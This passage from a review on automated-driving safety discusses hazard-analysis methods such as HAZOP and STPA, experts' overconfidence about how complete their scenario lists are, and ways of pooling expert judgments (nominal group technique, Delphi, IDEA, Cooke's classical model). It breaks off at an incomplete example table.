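Zhu's method starts from a driving scenario. Experts first split the scenario into phases, note what the automated car should do in each, and list the relevant things around it. They then use a look-up table, based on HAZOP guide words, to find the wrong manoeuvres the car could perform instead, and keep the dangerous ones. Finally, they fill in a matrix for each dangerous manoeuvre. The rows are things in the scene, and the columns are stages of the driving system, from access to information to action. For each cell, the experts ask whether that thing could affect that stage in a way that produces the manoeuvre.

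In one worked example, the car should pass a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the lane, and the dangerous manoeuvre is an unexpected halt with traffic behind. The matrix produced several possible causes:

- Radar reflections from a steep slope could look like an obstacle.
- The cyclist could be so close to a bike rack that the software can't separate the two.
- The planner could misread a hand gesture as a sign that the cyclist is about to move back into the lane.

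The same procedure works for our pedestrian example. An expert might fill in the pedestrian row of the planning column with a pedestrian who waves the car on while standing in its way.

Zhu tried the method with 16 developers and test engineers in four workshops, each planned for two and a half hours. They analysed ten scenarios from 192 minutes of video of ordinary driving in Hamburg and produced 122 difficult conditions. Only 15 appeared in more than one scenario. Zhu reasonably takes this as a sign that each scenario is worth analysing closely. It also suggests that an eleventh scenario would have added more conditions, so the catalogue was probably far from complete. However, the conditions fell into eight broad groups that kept recurring, such as occlusion and road condition.

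Most of the conditions concerned sensing, and digital information such as network signals produced the fewest. Zhu notes that the experts' backgrounds may partly explain the emphasis on moving objects and temporary changes to the road. The experts also worked with a general model of a driving system instead of a real one, so some of the conditions may not affect a particular car.

Zhu turns a condition into a test by adding it to a scenario that the system has already passed. If the car stops for a pedestrian in ordinary daylight but not in low sun, the low sun probably caused the failure. If engineers built a new low-sun scenario instead and the car failed, they wouldn't know whether the sun was the cause or the car couldn't handle that crossing at all.

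The procedure uses the three levels of detail described earlier. At the first level, where the scenario is described in words, the experts check that the condition fits the scenario. A condition about faded lane markings, for example, needs a road with lane markings. At the second level they set parameter ranges, such as the height and direction of the sun, and at the third they choose exact values. Other road users must be able to keep their original paths. This makes failures easier to explain, but the test can miss changes in behavior that the condition would cause, such as pedestrians running when it rains.

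### A shuttle bus in Waterloo

In *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Sun, Zhang and colleagues combined HAZOP and STPA for WATonoBus, an automated shuttle on the University of Waterloo's ring road. They drew the control structure and applied guide words to each module, finding 35 malfunctions and five main hazards that could lead to a crash. They then identified unsafe control actions and their causes, and used the results to set up simulated tests of the planning software.

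In the set-up for a junction with stop signs on every approach, other vehicles could be in five positions. Each position was either empty or held one of three types of vehicle, so there were 4⁵ = 1,024 arrangements. Combining these with zero, one or two pedestrians gave 3,072 configurations, and 1,130 of them led to errors. The team had designed the cases to challenge the bus, so this high share is a poor guide to how often the bus would fail in service.

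Sun and colleagues represented poor perception as errors in the measured positions of other road users, rather than modelling rain or fog directly. They increased the errors until the bus no longer met the requirement, which happened at about 0.47 metres in the lane-following test. One number can therefore represent many triggering conditions, which saves a lot of work. But position errors don't represent some failures well, such as when the system doesn't detect a pedestrian at all.

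Expert judgment still shaped the first and last steps of building the suite. The three basic situations (following a lane, crossing a junction and pulling in at a stop) came from recordings of earlier test drives, not from the hazard analysis. The team then filtered out driving they considered unrealistic, including U-turns and reversing where the rules forbid them. At the bus stop, they assumed that other vehicles never reverse, though they acknowledged that real drivers sometimes do.

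### How much depends on the method

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older techniques, fault tree analysis (FTA) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FTA, analysts start with a known accident or hazard and work down through the combinations of events that could cause it. In FMEA, they start with each component, ask how it could fail, and work up to the effect on the whole system.

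The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, 16 of them master's students. Most had little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided them into three groups of seven and trained them for two hours in each technique. Every group used all three techniques, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They had two hours per task to list software safety requirements. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then counted the requirements and sorted them into types, such as those for a missing input or a wrong output.

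| Technique | Mean share of all requirements | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness were all statistically significant, and STPA took significantly longer than either of the other techniques. The students rated all three about equally easy to use and understand.

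The study calls the first measure recall, which is a little misleading. The three means add up to 100%, so the denominator seems to be the total length of the three lists, with requirements that appear on more than one list counted each time. The 44% is therefore STPA's share of what the students reported, not of the requirements a perfect analysis would contain. A longer list also isn't necessarily better. Compared with FMEA, STPA produced about 36% more requirements in 23% more time, so the extra time may account for much of its lead, though probably not all. Each mean also comes from only three group reports.

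Sulaman and colleagues, by contrast, found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results for a car collision-avoidance system. They carried out an FMEA and compared it with an STPA from one of their earlier studies. Because this was a qualitative case study of one system, it doesn't refute the Stuttgart experiment. But it is closer to automated driving than that experiment was, and it makes a large general advantage for STPA less likely.

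Other comparisons reveal less about what the methods find. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) evaluated the four methods on automatic emergency braking, using a framework for assessing how readily people accept and use a technology. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* prefers STPA to functional hazard analysis, which examines failures function by function. A team choosing a method would learn more from a contest in which experienced engineers analyse a system whose dangerous scenarios the organisers already know.

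### How much depends on the team

Experts who agree on a hazard may still disagree about how serious it is. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 12 practitioners from Europe and North America, eight of them self-described specialists in automotive functional safety.

The practitioners rated hazards according to ISO 26262, the standard for harm caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. The rating combines three judgments: how severe the injuries would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how easily people could still avoid harm. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. Hazards below A are rated QM, for "quality management", and the standard sets no special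 requirements for them. In a common situation that is hard to control, a hazard is rated C if the injuries would be severe but survivable, and D if they would probably be fatal.

The practitioners rated two events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one, the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes without reason. They worked in three groups of four, and the organisers reshuffled the groups after the first round.

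For the collision, in which a pod drives into a pedestrian, the groups of experienced specialists first chose levels A, B and C. After the reshuffle, two groups chose C and the third chose QM, which means that no special safety requirements are needed.

Before the third round, the organisers gave the groups rules that linked the severity and controllability ratings to quantities such as speed and distance. The groups again gave three different ratings for each event. In the last round, after another reshuffle, they all gave the unnecessary braking an A but still disagreed about the collision. That agreement was partly luck, since one group rated the severity of the braking higher than the others did and still arrived at A. The organisers had written no rule for how often the situation occurs because they thought the answer was almost certain, but for the collision that rating varied more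 than severity or controllability.

The study was one small workshop, and the pod fit poorly with a standard that defines controllability partly by what a driver can do. The practitioners were also given the hazards, so the study doesn't show whether they would have identified the same ones. But the ratings affect how thoroughly engineers test. Khastgir and colleagues add that manufacturers have a financial reason to prefer low levels, which makes it more worrying that competent people can defend such different levels.

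*SAHARA* (Kemmann, 2015), a thesis, describes the usual automotive process as unstructured and reliant on creativity techniques, and proposes a more structured alternative. More structure may help, but the pod workshop suggests that some of the disagreement would shift to how people interpret the rules.

### Evidence from chemical plants

The clearest evidence that teams find different hazards comes from the process industries. In *PHAs at Identical Plants*, Schmidt and Herbig (2019) compared HAZOPs of two processes, each run at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in the studies of all the sites. They attribute the differences partly to how teams applied the method and judged likelihood and consequences. In their view, a HAZOP is disciplined and documents the team's judgments, but it isn't objective. If several teams analyse the same system, the overlap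 between their lists can help to estimate how many hazards they all missed.

The name HAZOP covers a range of practices. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten offshore operators after Britain introduced safety-case rules for the industry in 1992. A large majority had modified the standard guidelines in their own way. Some recorded an entry for every guide word, while others recorded only the problems that required action. The shorter records make it hard to tell whether a team dismissed a hazard or never thought of it.

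These findings don't carry over directly to driving. A plant has drawings that show every pipe, and "more flow" has a fairly clear meaning for each one. There is no such drawing for a road, and the people on it don't follow a design. A learned perception system is even harder to analyse, since nobody has specified how it should respond to every possible image. But Schmidt and Herbig acknowledge that supposedly identical plants rarely are, so some of the differences between their studies may reflect real differences between the plants. That couldn't explain disagreement between two teams analysing the same driving software. On balance, there is little reason to expect teams to agree more about roads than about plants, but the one-site-or-all-sites result shouldn't be used as an estimate for automated driving.

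### Do guide words find what free listing would skip?

Defenders of HAZOP can reply that disagreement between teams is irrelevant, because guide words are meant to make people look beyond the dangers that come to mind, which are often those they have met before. A team using guide words has to consider braking that is late, weak or unnecessary, even if nobody in the room has ever seen it happen. Rushton and colleagues make a version of this argument, crediting HAZOP with a high level of completeness in the deviations that a team considers. They add that the team may still fail to recognise a cause or a consequence, and that going through so many combinations can become tedious.

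In Zhu's workshops, sensor specialists knew a great deal about particular sensor problems but tended to drift from the systematic analysis to discuss them. One participant said the method was good for finding conditions that involve other road users' behaviour.

The fourth workshop, by contrast, gives little reason to think that the guide-word steps were what made the experts productive. Six experts spent most of the session learning the full method and applying it to one scenario, which produced 20 conditions. They then used the matrix without any scenario, in an exercise planned for only 20 minutes, and produced 43. The comparison isn't fair, because they had already practised, and general conditions may be quicker to write down than ones for a particular scenario. The matrix also still prompted them, so they weren't listing conditions entirely freely. One expert would have preferred to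 brainstorm first and then use the framework to narrow things down.

A more convincing test would give similar teams equal time, some with guide words and some without, and compare the hazards they list with hazards found independently. The Stuttgart experiment had no group that worked without a method. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) comes closer to this test. It compared real HAZOPs in the oil and gas industry with a "cold eyes" what-if review, but a what-if review is also structured.

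The shuttle bus in Waterloo suggests that guide words can identify a kind of failure without identifying the scenario in which it occurs. Sun and colleagues' analysis included planning software that gets stuck in the wrong state, which is what the guide word "loss of function" means for a planner. Simulations that ran through the possible arrangements of traffic then showed the bus stuck in the middle of the junction when other vehicles occupied two particular positions, a case that the STPA hadn't identified.

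## What individual experts leave out, and how complete they think their lists are

Guide words and control diagrams direct engineers' attention, but somebody still has to think of the parked vans or the cyclist who hides the pedestrian. Around 1980, two groups of American psychologists measured how many possibilities people fail to think of, and whether they notice what they have missed. None of the experiments involved automated driving, but most asked people to list explanations or ideas from memory, which is close to what an engineer does when filling in the last column of a HAZOP table.

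### A fault tree with missing branches

The best-known experiment, in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), used a tree diagram of the reasons a car might not start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and mischief. A seventh was labelled "all other problems".

The same researchers describe the procedure in a later paper, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). College students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. One group saw the full tree. The other two groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions included a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

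Students with the full tree put 7.8% of the delays under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. For students whose tree lacked those three branches, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8% to include that 39%, but it only doubled, to roughly 16%. These students assigned about four fifths of the missing branches' share to the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems instead.

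A second study replicated this and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. An incomplete list of dangers may therefore make the whole activity look safer.

The researchers also ran the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. According to Slovic and colleagues, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. But in a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, participants with more knowledge of the domain were more accurate and less biased than those with less, though they still didn't adjust fully for what was missing. Knowledge probably helps, but it would be unwise to rely on it to reveal what is missing.

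The participants judged a list that someone else had written, so the experiment models an approval authority reading a manufacturer's scenarios better than it models the engineers who wrote them.

### Lists made from memory

For the dissertation *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, Mehle gave written descriptions of faulty cars to expert mechanics from the University of Oklahoma's motor pool and to undergraduates who said they knew something about cars. Both groups thought aloud while making their own lists of possible causes. Gettys, Manning and colleagues (1980) report in *Hypothesis Generation* that the mechanics averaged 3.36 causes per problem and the undergraduates 3.43.

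Mehle pooled everyone's lists and removed the illogical entries, which left an average of 17.8 causes per problem. A mathematical model gave an estimated total of 21.5, including causes that nobody had mentioned. The average mechanic had listed about one in six of them.

Both groups were also far too confident. Suppose one mechanic is 80% sure that the cause is a, b or c, and another is 80% sure that it is d, e or f. They can't both be right, because the probabilities add up to 160%. Mehle applied the same reasoning to all the participants' estimates, and the total for the pooled list came to 504%.

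The mechanics' lists may still have been better than the students', even though the counts were equal. Mehle had no authoritative list of causes and couldn't separate likely ones from far-fetched ones. A mechanic who names the three most likely causes and starts work may be doing the job well.

Another experiment at Oklahoma used 166,858 enrolment records to measure the quality of participants' lists. Participants saw one or three courses that a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in, leaving out any with a probability below 2%. A perfect list would have contained the right subject about 90% of the time. Lists by junior and senior students contained it 48% of the time, and those by professional curriculum advisers, who knew the courses very well, 51%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

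*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarises six years of this work, including studies in which people listed possible actions instead of explanations. In one, students played representatives on a committee that had to solve the university's parking shortage. They had no time limit and could write down any idea, good or bad. The researchers sorted everyone's ideas into a tree of main categories and variations, and had other people rate how useful each idea was.

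The typical student listed about 11 ideas, of which two or three were good enough to be serious candidates. The pooled list had 25 of that quality. Almost two thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was writing about at the time. Only 7% suggested the highest-rated idea, improving the local trolley and bus services.

In a follow-up, the researchers offered some participants up to a dollar for each good idea and others 50 cents for every idea. Neither payment made much difference, so laziness is an unlikely explanation for the missing ideas. When asked how many good ideas were still missing, participants gave median answers between 2.5 and 3, and participants in another study thought four or five reasonable ideas were missing. The actual number was above 20.

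The figure of 25 depends on the researchers' cutoff for a good idea, which was near the middle of the rating scale. Gettys notes that other cutoffs led to similar conclusions, and that more participants would have made the pooled list longer. A more serious limitation is that nearly all of these results come from one laboratory, and the work on actions used only a couple of problems. Gettys mentions similar results by Pitz, Sachs and Heerboth (1980) and invites sceptics to test the findings with other tasks.

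### Why the gaps stay hidden

Gettys and colleagues attribute both the short lists and the misplaced confidence in them to memory. In their model, a person thinks of an explanation when two or three of the available facts suggest it, quickly checks it against the other facts, and keeps it if it fits. To judge whether the list is complete, the person has to estimate how much is missing, which means searching the same memory with the same cues. The person will probably overlook the same explanations again, and so concludes that little is missing.

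This is an example of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge things as likely or frequent if examples come to mind easily. It often works, because common events are usually easier to remember, but it goes wrong when something else makes an event memorable. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes did, when strokes killed about 11 times as many.

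If the memory explanation is right, helping people think of missing items should make them less sure that the right one is among the items they already have. The Oklahoma group tested this with the task about students' majors. One group of participants estimated the probability that the right subject was on a short list from the researchers. A second group first tried to name subjects missing from the list, and a third first saw examples of such subjects. Neither step changed the true probability, but both made the estimates less excessive. Some error remained, so the researchers concluded that poor availability explained at least part of the overestimation.

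People who had made their own list overestimated its completeness even more than people who were given one. Gettys and colleagues suggest that the first group had already written down nearly everything they could think of, so they had few ideas left to help them imagine what was missing.

In another early experiment from the same laboratory, people added explanations to a list mostly when new facts counted against the ones they had, and they tended to accept only those that could compete with the best so far. This rule is sensible for finding out why one car won't start but poor for a test suite, where an unlikely scenario can matter because nobody has tested it.

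The fault-tree result also has explanations that don't involve a failure of memory. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability against two of them:

- **Ambiguity.** Some causes fit more than one branch. If the ignition branch is gone, a person may remember an ignition fault perfectly well and count it as a battery problem.
- **Credibility.** People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. If so, a small number under "all other problems" would be a reasonable inference and not an oversight.

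To separate the effects of credibility, availability and ambiguity, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was and observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into branches. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the underestimate. Availability contributed to it, and so did ambiguity when the tree's designers couldn't eliminate it. Ambiguity would be hard to avoid in a scenario list. A motorcycle cutting in on a wet road could belong under vehicle types, manoeuvres or weather, and a reviewer who sees those three headings may feel the list covers it even if no scenario combines them.

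### Ranges that are too narrow

A list can also be incomplete because its parameter ranges are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues quote research by Kates from 1962 on people who manage property on flood plains. These managers seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit on the losses they had to worry about. Similarly, an engineer choosing the shortest cut-in gap to test could easily stop at the shortest one they remember.

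People also tend to set ranges too narrowly when asked directly for the limits of an uncertain quantity. In experiments with diverse groups, ranges that were supposed to miss the true value 2% of the time missed it 20 to 50% of the time. Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it. These were not independent tests, since one unusual feature of the site could have misled everyone, but the result still suggests that a narrow range from a recognised specialist needs supporting evidence.

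### First ideas and prompts

People's first idea affects the ideas they think of next. In one Oklahoma experiment, participants had to guess a place where most people stay only briefly, the smells are unusual and the gates open only during business hours. They were more likely to add restaurants and flower shops if the researchers suggested a bakery, and chemical plants and public toilets if the researchers suggested a dump. This bias almost disappeared among participants who managed to follow an instruction to find an explanation that fitted the facts "for another reason".

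Another study used a task closer to writing test scenarios. Participants read about a young man who takes over his father's car dealership, and wrote a plausible story in which the dealership succeeds or fails because of his personality or the economy. They then wrote at least five alternative stories. Gettys reports that the numbers of successes and failures among the alternatives were about the same whichever story came first, but that the alternatives tended to use the same causes as the first story. For example, someone who had explained a success by the man's personality kept using that cause and neglected the economy. Similarly, an engineer whose first scenario involves an aggressive driver might write five more about drivers and none about low sun.

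Prompts can help people think of ideas they have missed. In another parking experiment, researchers waited until participants said they had run out of ideas. They then gave some participants general hints, such as finding more parking without building any, and gave others a specific example of the same strategy, such as painting the lines closer together.

| Mean gain after the prompt | General hints | Specific examples |
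|---|---|---|
| Main categories, out of 6 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Ideas, out of 40 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

The participants knew more than they had written down. They could turn a general hint into a concrete idea, but they rarely recognized the general strategy behind an example.

This is some of the better evidence for guide words, which are also general hints. It suggests that asking a team "what if braking comes late?" works better than showing them a scenario with a child between two vans and asking for similar ones. The benefit in practice is probably smaller, because the researchers knew the main categories of solution when they wrote their hints, while the people who chose the guide words for HAZOP had no list of the hazards that a team of driving engineers would overlook.

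### People who did well

A few people made nearly complete lists of actions. The researchers discovered this by accident when they asked graduate students in experimental psychology how the department could recruit and keep good graduate students. These students typically produced better ideas than undergraduates had in the earlier studies, and three to four times as many.

Gettys concluded that the graduate students succeeded because of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas, and not because of expertise. They also did well on a problem they had no special knowledge of, finding somewhere to live for a penniless Canadian friend. They covered an average of 5.0 of the six main categories of solution, against 3.2 for undergraduates. They also scored nearly twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, which asks for unusual uses of things like coat hangers. Gettys estimated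 that only the top few per cent of the population have enough of this ability.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Scores on the test correlated with performance at 0.43 to 0.49, but graduate students and undergraduates differ in many other ways that could affect both. In one study where the task was to find explanations, the test correlated with performance at 0.51, but people who scored above the median on both of the skills behind it found an average of only 3.6 of about 26 good explanations per problem, compared with 2.15 for people below the median on both. Hiring people who score well on the test may improve a scenario list, but it probably won't complete it.

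There is less evidence on experts than the general conclusions suggest. Only two of the Oklahoma studies of explanations used experts, those with the mechanics and the curriculum advisers. The researchers chose tasks that students could also do, which ruled out problems where specialist knowledge would have made the biggest difference. For example, a radar engineer can list ways for a radar to fail that an undergraduate has never heard of.

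### Teams with documents, data and weeks of time

An engineering team can return to its list many times, but extra time alone helped little with the parking problem. Participants who came back after a week added an average of 0.9 main categories, and most of their new ideas were variations on old ones. However, they hadn't spent that week reading accident reports or driving the car, as engineers can. Brief training in how to analyse a shortage helped more, leading people to suggest more ways of using existing spaces and reducing demand. Untrained participants mostly suggested more car parks and forms of transport.

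Documents make up for poor recall more directly, because people can recognise a good possibility they couldn't remember. In the experiment with the curriculum advisers, a computer suggested further subjects from a store of associations supplied by other people. With its help, the advisers' lists contained the right answer 60% of the time instead of 51%. A catalogue of scenarios or a crash database should help engineers in the same way. But Gettys and colleagues point out that reference books mostly cover common problems and usually don't suggest explanations for rare combinations of symptoms. Rare combinations are also what a team is most likely to miss in traffic.

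The result of two or three good ideas out of 25 came from students working alone, without notes, on a problem they had first seen that day. Specialists on a team can also fill some of one another's gaps. For these reasons, the result is almost no evidence of what share of the relevant scenarios a professional team would find.

The experiments may underestimate how much scenario lists leave out, because they measured failures to recall things that somebody in the study knew. Better recall wouldn't help experts list scenarios in which a learned system fails in a way that nobody knows about yet, as Interfuser did with the car that stopped slightly over the lane line.

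Overconfidence about completeness is more likely to carry over to engineering teams. A document doesn't show what its writers forgot, and a team learns about a missing scenario from traffic much more slowly than a mechanic learns from a car that still won't start. The finding matters most when a team decides to stop looking for scenarios. Two of the practitioners interviewed in 2026 relied partly on experience for that decision. The Oklahoma results suggest first spending some time naming things that aren't on the list. Asking an outsider to decide should also help, because people overestimated their own lists most. But the outsider needs to write down some scenarios before reading the team's list, or the missing ones may be as hard to notice as the missing branches were for the mechanics.

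## Eliciting and combining the judgments of several experts

If one expert's list of scenarios is too short, the team can ask several experts. How to combine their answers depends on whether the team wants a list or a number. When experts list scenarios, a scenario is worth having even if only one of them thought of it. When they estimate a number, such as how often a car cuts in less than 10 metres ahead, the team has to combine their estimates into a single figure. Discussion tends to make people worse at listing and better at estimating, so a team that does both in one meeting will probably do one of them badly.

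### Listing together or apart

The Oklahoma laboratory that measured what individuals leave out also tested groups. In one experiment, participants again listed the subjects a student might be majoring in, and the researchers calculated the probability that each list contained the right one. People working alone averaged 0.335, and groups of four who discussed the problem averaged 0.427. When the researchers merged the lists of four people who had worked alone, the probability was 0.540. Gettys attributed the merged lists' gain of 0.205 over individuals to the four people's combined knowledge, and the discussion groups' shortfall of 0.113 from the merged lists to the discussion itself.

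The laboratory then gave the parking problem to pairs. Some pairs talked, some worked separately and had their lists merged, and some sat in different rooms at computers that passed each person's ideas to the other. To limit social effects, the researchers let participants in the computer exchange believe that the ideas came from an AI program. Pairs who talked did no better than one person alone and clearly worse than the other two groups of pairs. Exchanging ideas by computer improved performance by an estimated 6.9% over merging separate lists, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pairs who exchanged ideas did list 41% more of them, though about two thirds of the extra ideas were small variations on something the partner had already written.

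Talking can limit how many ideas a group produces, partly because only one person can speak at a time, which psychologists call production blocking. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* describes an experiment in which groups that could speak whenever they liked produced as many ideas as the merged lists of people working alone. *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* reports that groups that talk produce fewer ideas per person as they grow, while groups that exchange ideas electronically tend to do better with eight or more members. So the format of the meeting seems to do more harm than hearing other people's ideas. Production blocking probably affects HAZOP meetings too, because the whole team works through one deviation at a time.

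Some driving scenarios need two people's knowledge. A radar engineer may know that a steel bridge joint produces a false echo but not whether the planning software would brake for it. A team can still combine such knowledge if people write their lists alone and only then meet. In the nominal group technique, roughly, each person answers alone, explains the answer to the others and then ranks all the answers privately, and a moderator combines the rankings. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes the technique as better than the Delphi method, described below, at stimulating creativity, though several studies suggest that its forecasts are less accurate. The list in the *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* was built in a similar way, with participants submitting candidate issues, scoring everyone's candidates privately, discussing them and scoring them again.

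### How much a pooled list covers

Suppose four experts work independently, and each has a 0.3 probability of naming any given scenario. All four will miss it with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so their pooled list should contain 76% of the scenarios. In general, if n independent experts each name a scenario with probability p, the pooled list will include it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

That 76% is too optimistic if some scenarios are harder to think of than others. Suppose each expert names half of the scenarios with probability 0.55 and the other half with probability 0.05. The average probability is still 0.3, but the pooled list contains only 57% of all scenarios and 19% of the hard half. Most of the experts' suggestions repeat easy scenarios that another expert has already named.

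Adding more experts of the same kind doesn't help much. It would take 45 of them to find 90% of the hard half, whereas seven would be enough if each expert had a 0.3 probability of naming any given scenario. It is better to choose experts who differ in which scenarios they find hard. Suppose two of the four experts know sensors and two know how people behave in traffic, and each pair finds easy what the other pair finds hard. Every scenario then has two experts who name it with probability 0.55 and two who name it with probability 0.05, and the pooled list contains 82% of the scenarios.

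| Panel of four | First half of scenarios | Second half | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario equally easy to think of | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| All four find the second half hard | 96% | 19% | 57% |
| Two find the first half hard, two the second | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Individual experts' lists are the same length in all three rows, so a team that chose its panel by list length couldn't tell these panels apart.

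The Oklahoma results suggest that real panels are closer to the middle row. If every right answer had been equally easy to think of, merging four lists that each scored 0.335 should have given more than 0.75, even allowing for the unlikely subjects that participants were told to leave out. The merged lists scored 0.540 instead. The participants were students at one university, which may be why they overlooked the same subjects.

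Experts with different backgrounds can still produce similar lists if they consult the same sources. Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025), in *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, gave 244 students three minutes to list uses for an umbrella or a shield, some with Google and some without. Umbrella uses were easy to find on Google, and students with access to it listed 9.7 on average, compared with 7.8 for those without. But when the researchers merged the lists of nine or more students, the groups without Google had more distinct uses. In the Google group, 19% of students began with the same three uses in the same order. Google was little help for the shield, and the merged lists were longer without it at every group size. When the researchers counted only high-quality ideas, the groups without Google still did better more often than those with it, but the two raters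 disagreed considerably.

Engineers who all start from the same scenario catalogue, or ask the same language model, could propose a less varied set of scenarios. They can reduce this risk by writing a list from memory before opening the catalogue, or by dividing the sources among themselves. A bus driver or someone who sets out roadworks will probably add more to the group than a fifth perception engineer.

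Some subjects may need less variety. *Eliciting patient-important outcomes through group brainstorming* reports on three sessions in which participants listed health outcomes that matter to patients. The sessions produced 38 distinct outcomes in total. The first session produced 33 of them, and any two sessions together covered more than 90%. The participants may have known the subject well, but the sessions would also overlap heavily if everyone had missed the same outcomes. This is the main difficulty in using overlap to estimate what is missing.

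### Delphi and IDEA

Once the team has a list of scenarios, it may want experts to assign numbers to them. The oldest formal method for this is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed early in the Cold War to forecast the effects of technology on warfare. Experts answer a questionnaire without knowing who gave which answer. A facilitator sends them a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and they answer again, for as many rounds as the facilitator thinks useful. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to sway the rest. The answers usually move closer together, but the panel can just as easily converge on a wrong number.

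The IDEA protocol is a newer variant that includes discussion but doesn't aim for agreement. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the two limits.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the experts compare their evidence and clear up what the question means.
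3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator averages the answers.

Each expert chooses their own level of confidence, so the facilitator has to rescale the ranges before comparing them. Suppose the question is how many times a car cuts in less than 10 metres ahead in 10,000 km of motorway driving. An expert answers 5 to 30, with a best estimate of 12, and is 60% sure of the range. To turn this into an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each limit by 80/60, which gives about 3 to 36. The expert can change the new range in the second round if it looks wrong.

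Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 76 people in eight groups. They asked participants to predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as wind speeds and the density of a coral-eating starfish, and later compared the answers with measurements. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering twice.

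Much of the benefit seems to have come from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow and corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion, when the true figure was 0.14. Similar misunderstandings can arise with scenarios, as Menzel and colleagues warned. If one expert measures the "gap" between bumpers and another measures it between the centres of the cars, their figures for the same cut-in will differ by several metres.

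The reef study also gives little support for choosing experts by reputation. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate participants. Peers named men as experts more than twice as often as women, although the men's 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time and the women's 81%. Hemming and colleagues note that they don't know the balance of men and women in the field, so the recommendations may partly reflect that balance.

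Averaging the answers of all 58 people was no better than using a group of five to nine. This is a further reason to separate estimating from listing. A few people are enough for an estimate, because the random errors in an average shrink quickly and then hardly matter. Many more people can keep adding to a list, particularly if the missing entries are the hard ones.

### Cooke's classical model

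Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert's final answer the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge uncertainty. Besides the questions under study, the experts answer perhaps ten "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives three values that, in the expert's judgment, the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

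Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, and the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If pₖ is the expected share for an interval, sₖ the share the expert actually got, and N the number of seed questions, the analyst calculates

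T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A low score means the expert's ranges fit the facts badly.

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so a second score measures information. The analyst takes the span of all the experts' values and the true answer, extends it by 10% at each end, and calculates Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), where rₖ is the share of the span that each of the expert's intervals takes up. The information score I is the average over the questions, and it rises as the ranges get narrower. Each expert's weight is then proportional to

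C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise

To choose the cut-off α, the analyst scores the weighted panel on the seed questions as if it were one more expert, and keeps the α that gives the highest product of the two scores.

Here is how this might work for three experts and ten questions. The information scores and the cut-off of 0.05 are made up, and each expert's misses fall evenly above and below the range.

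| Expert | True values outside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
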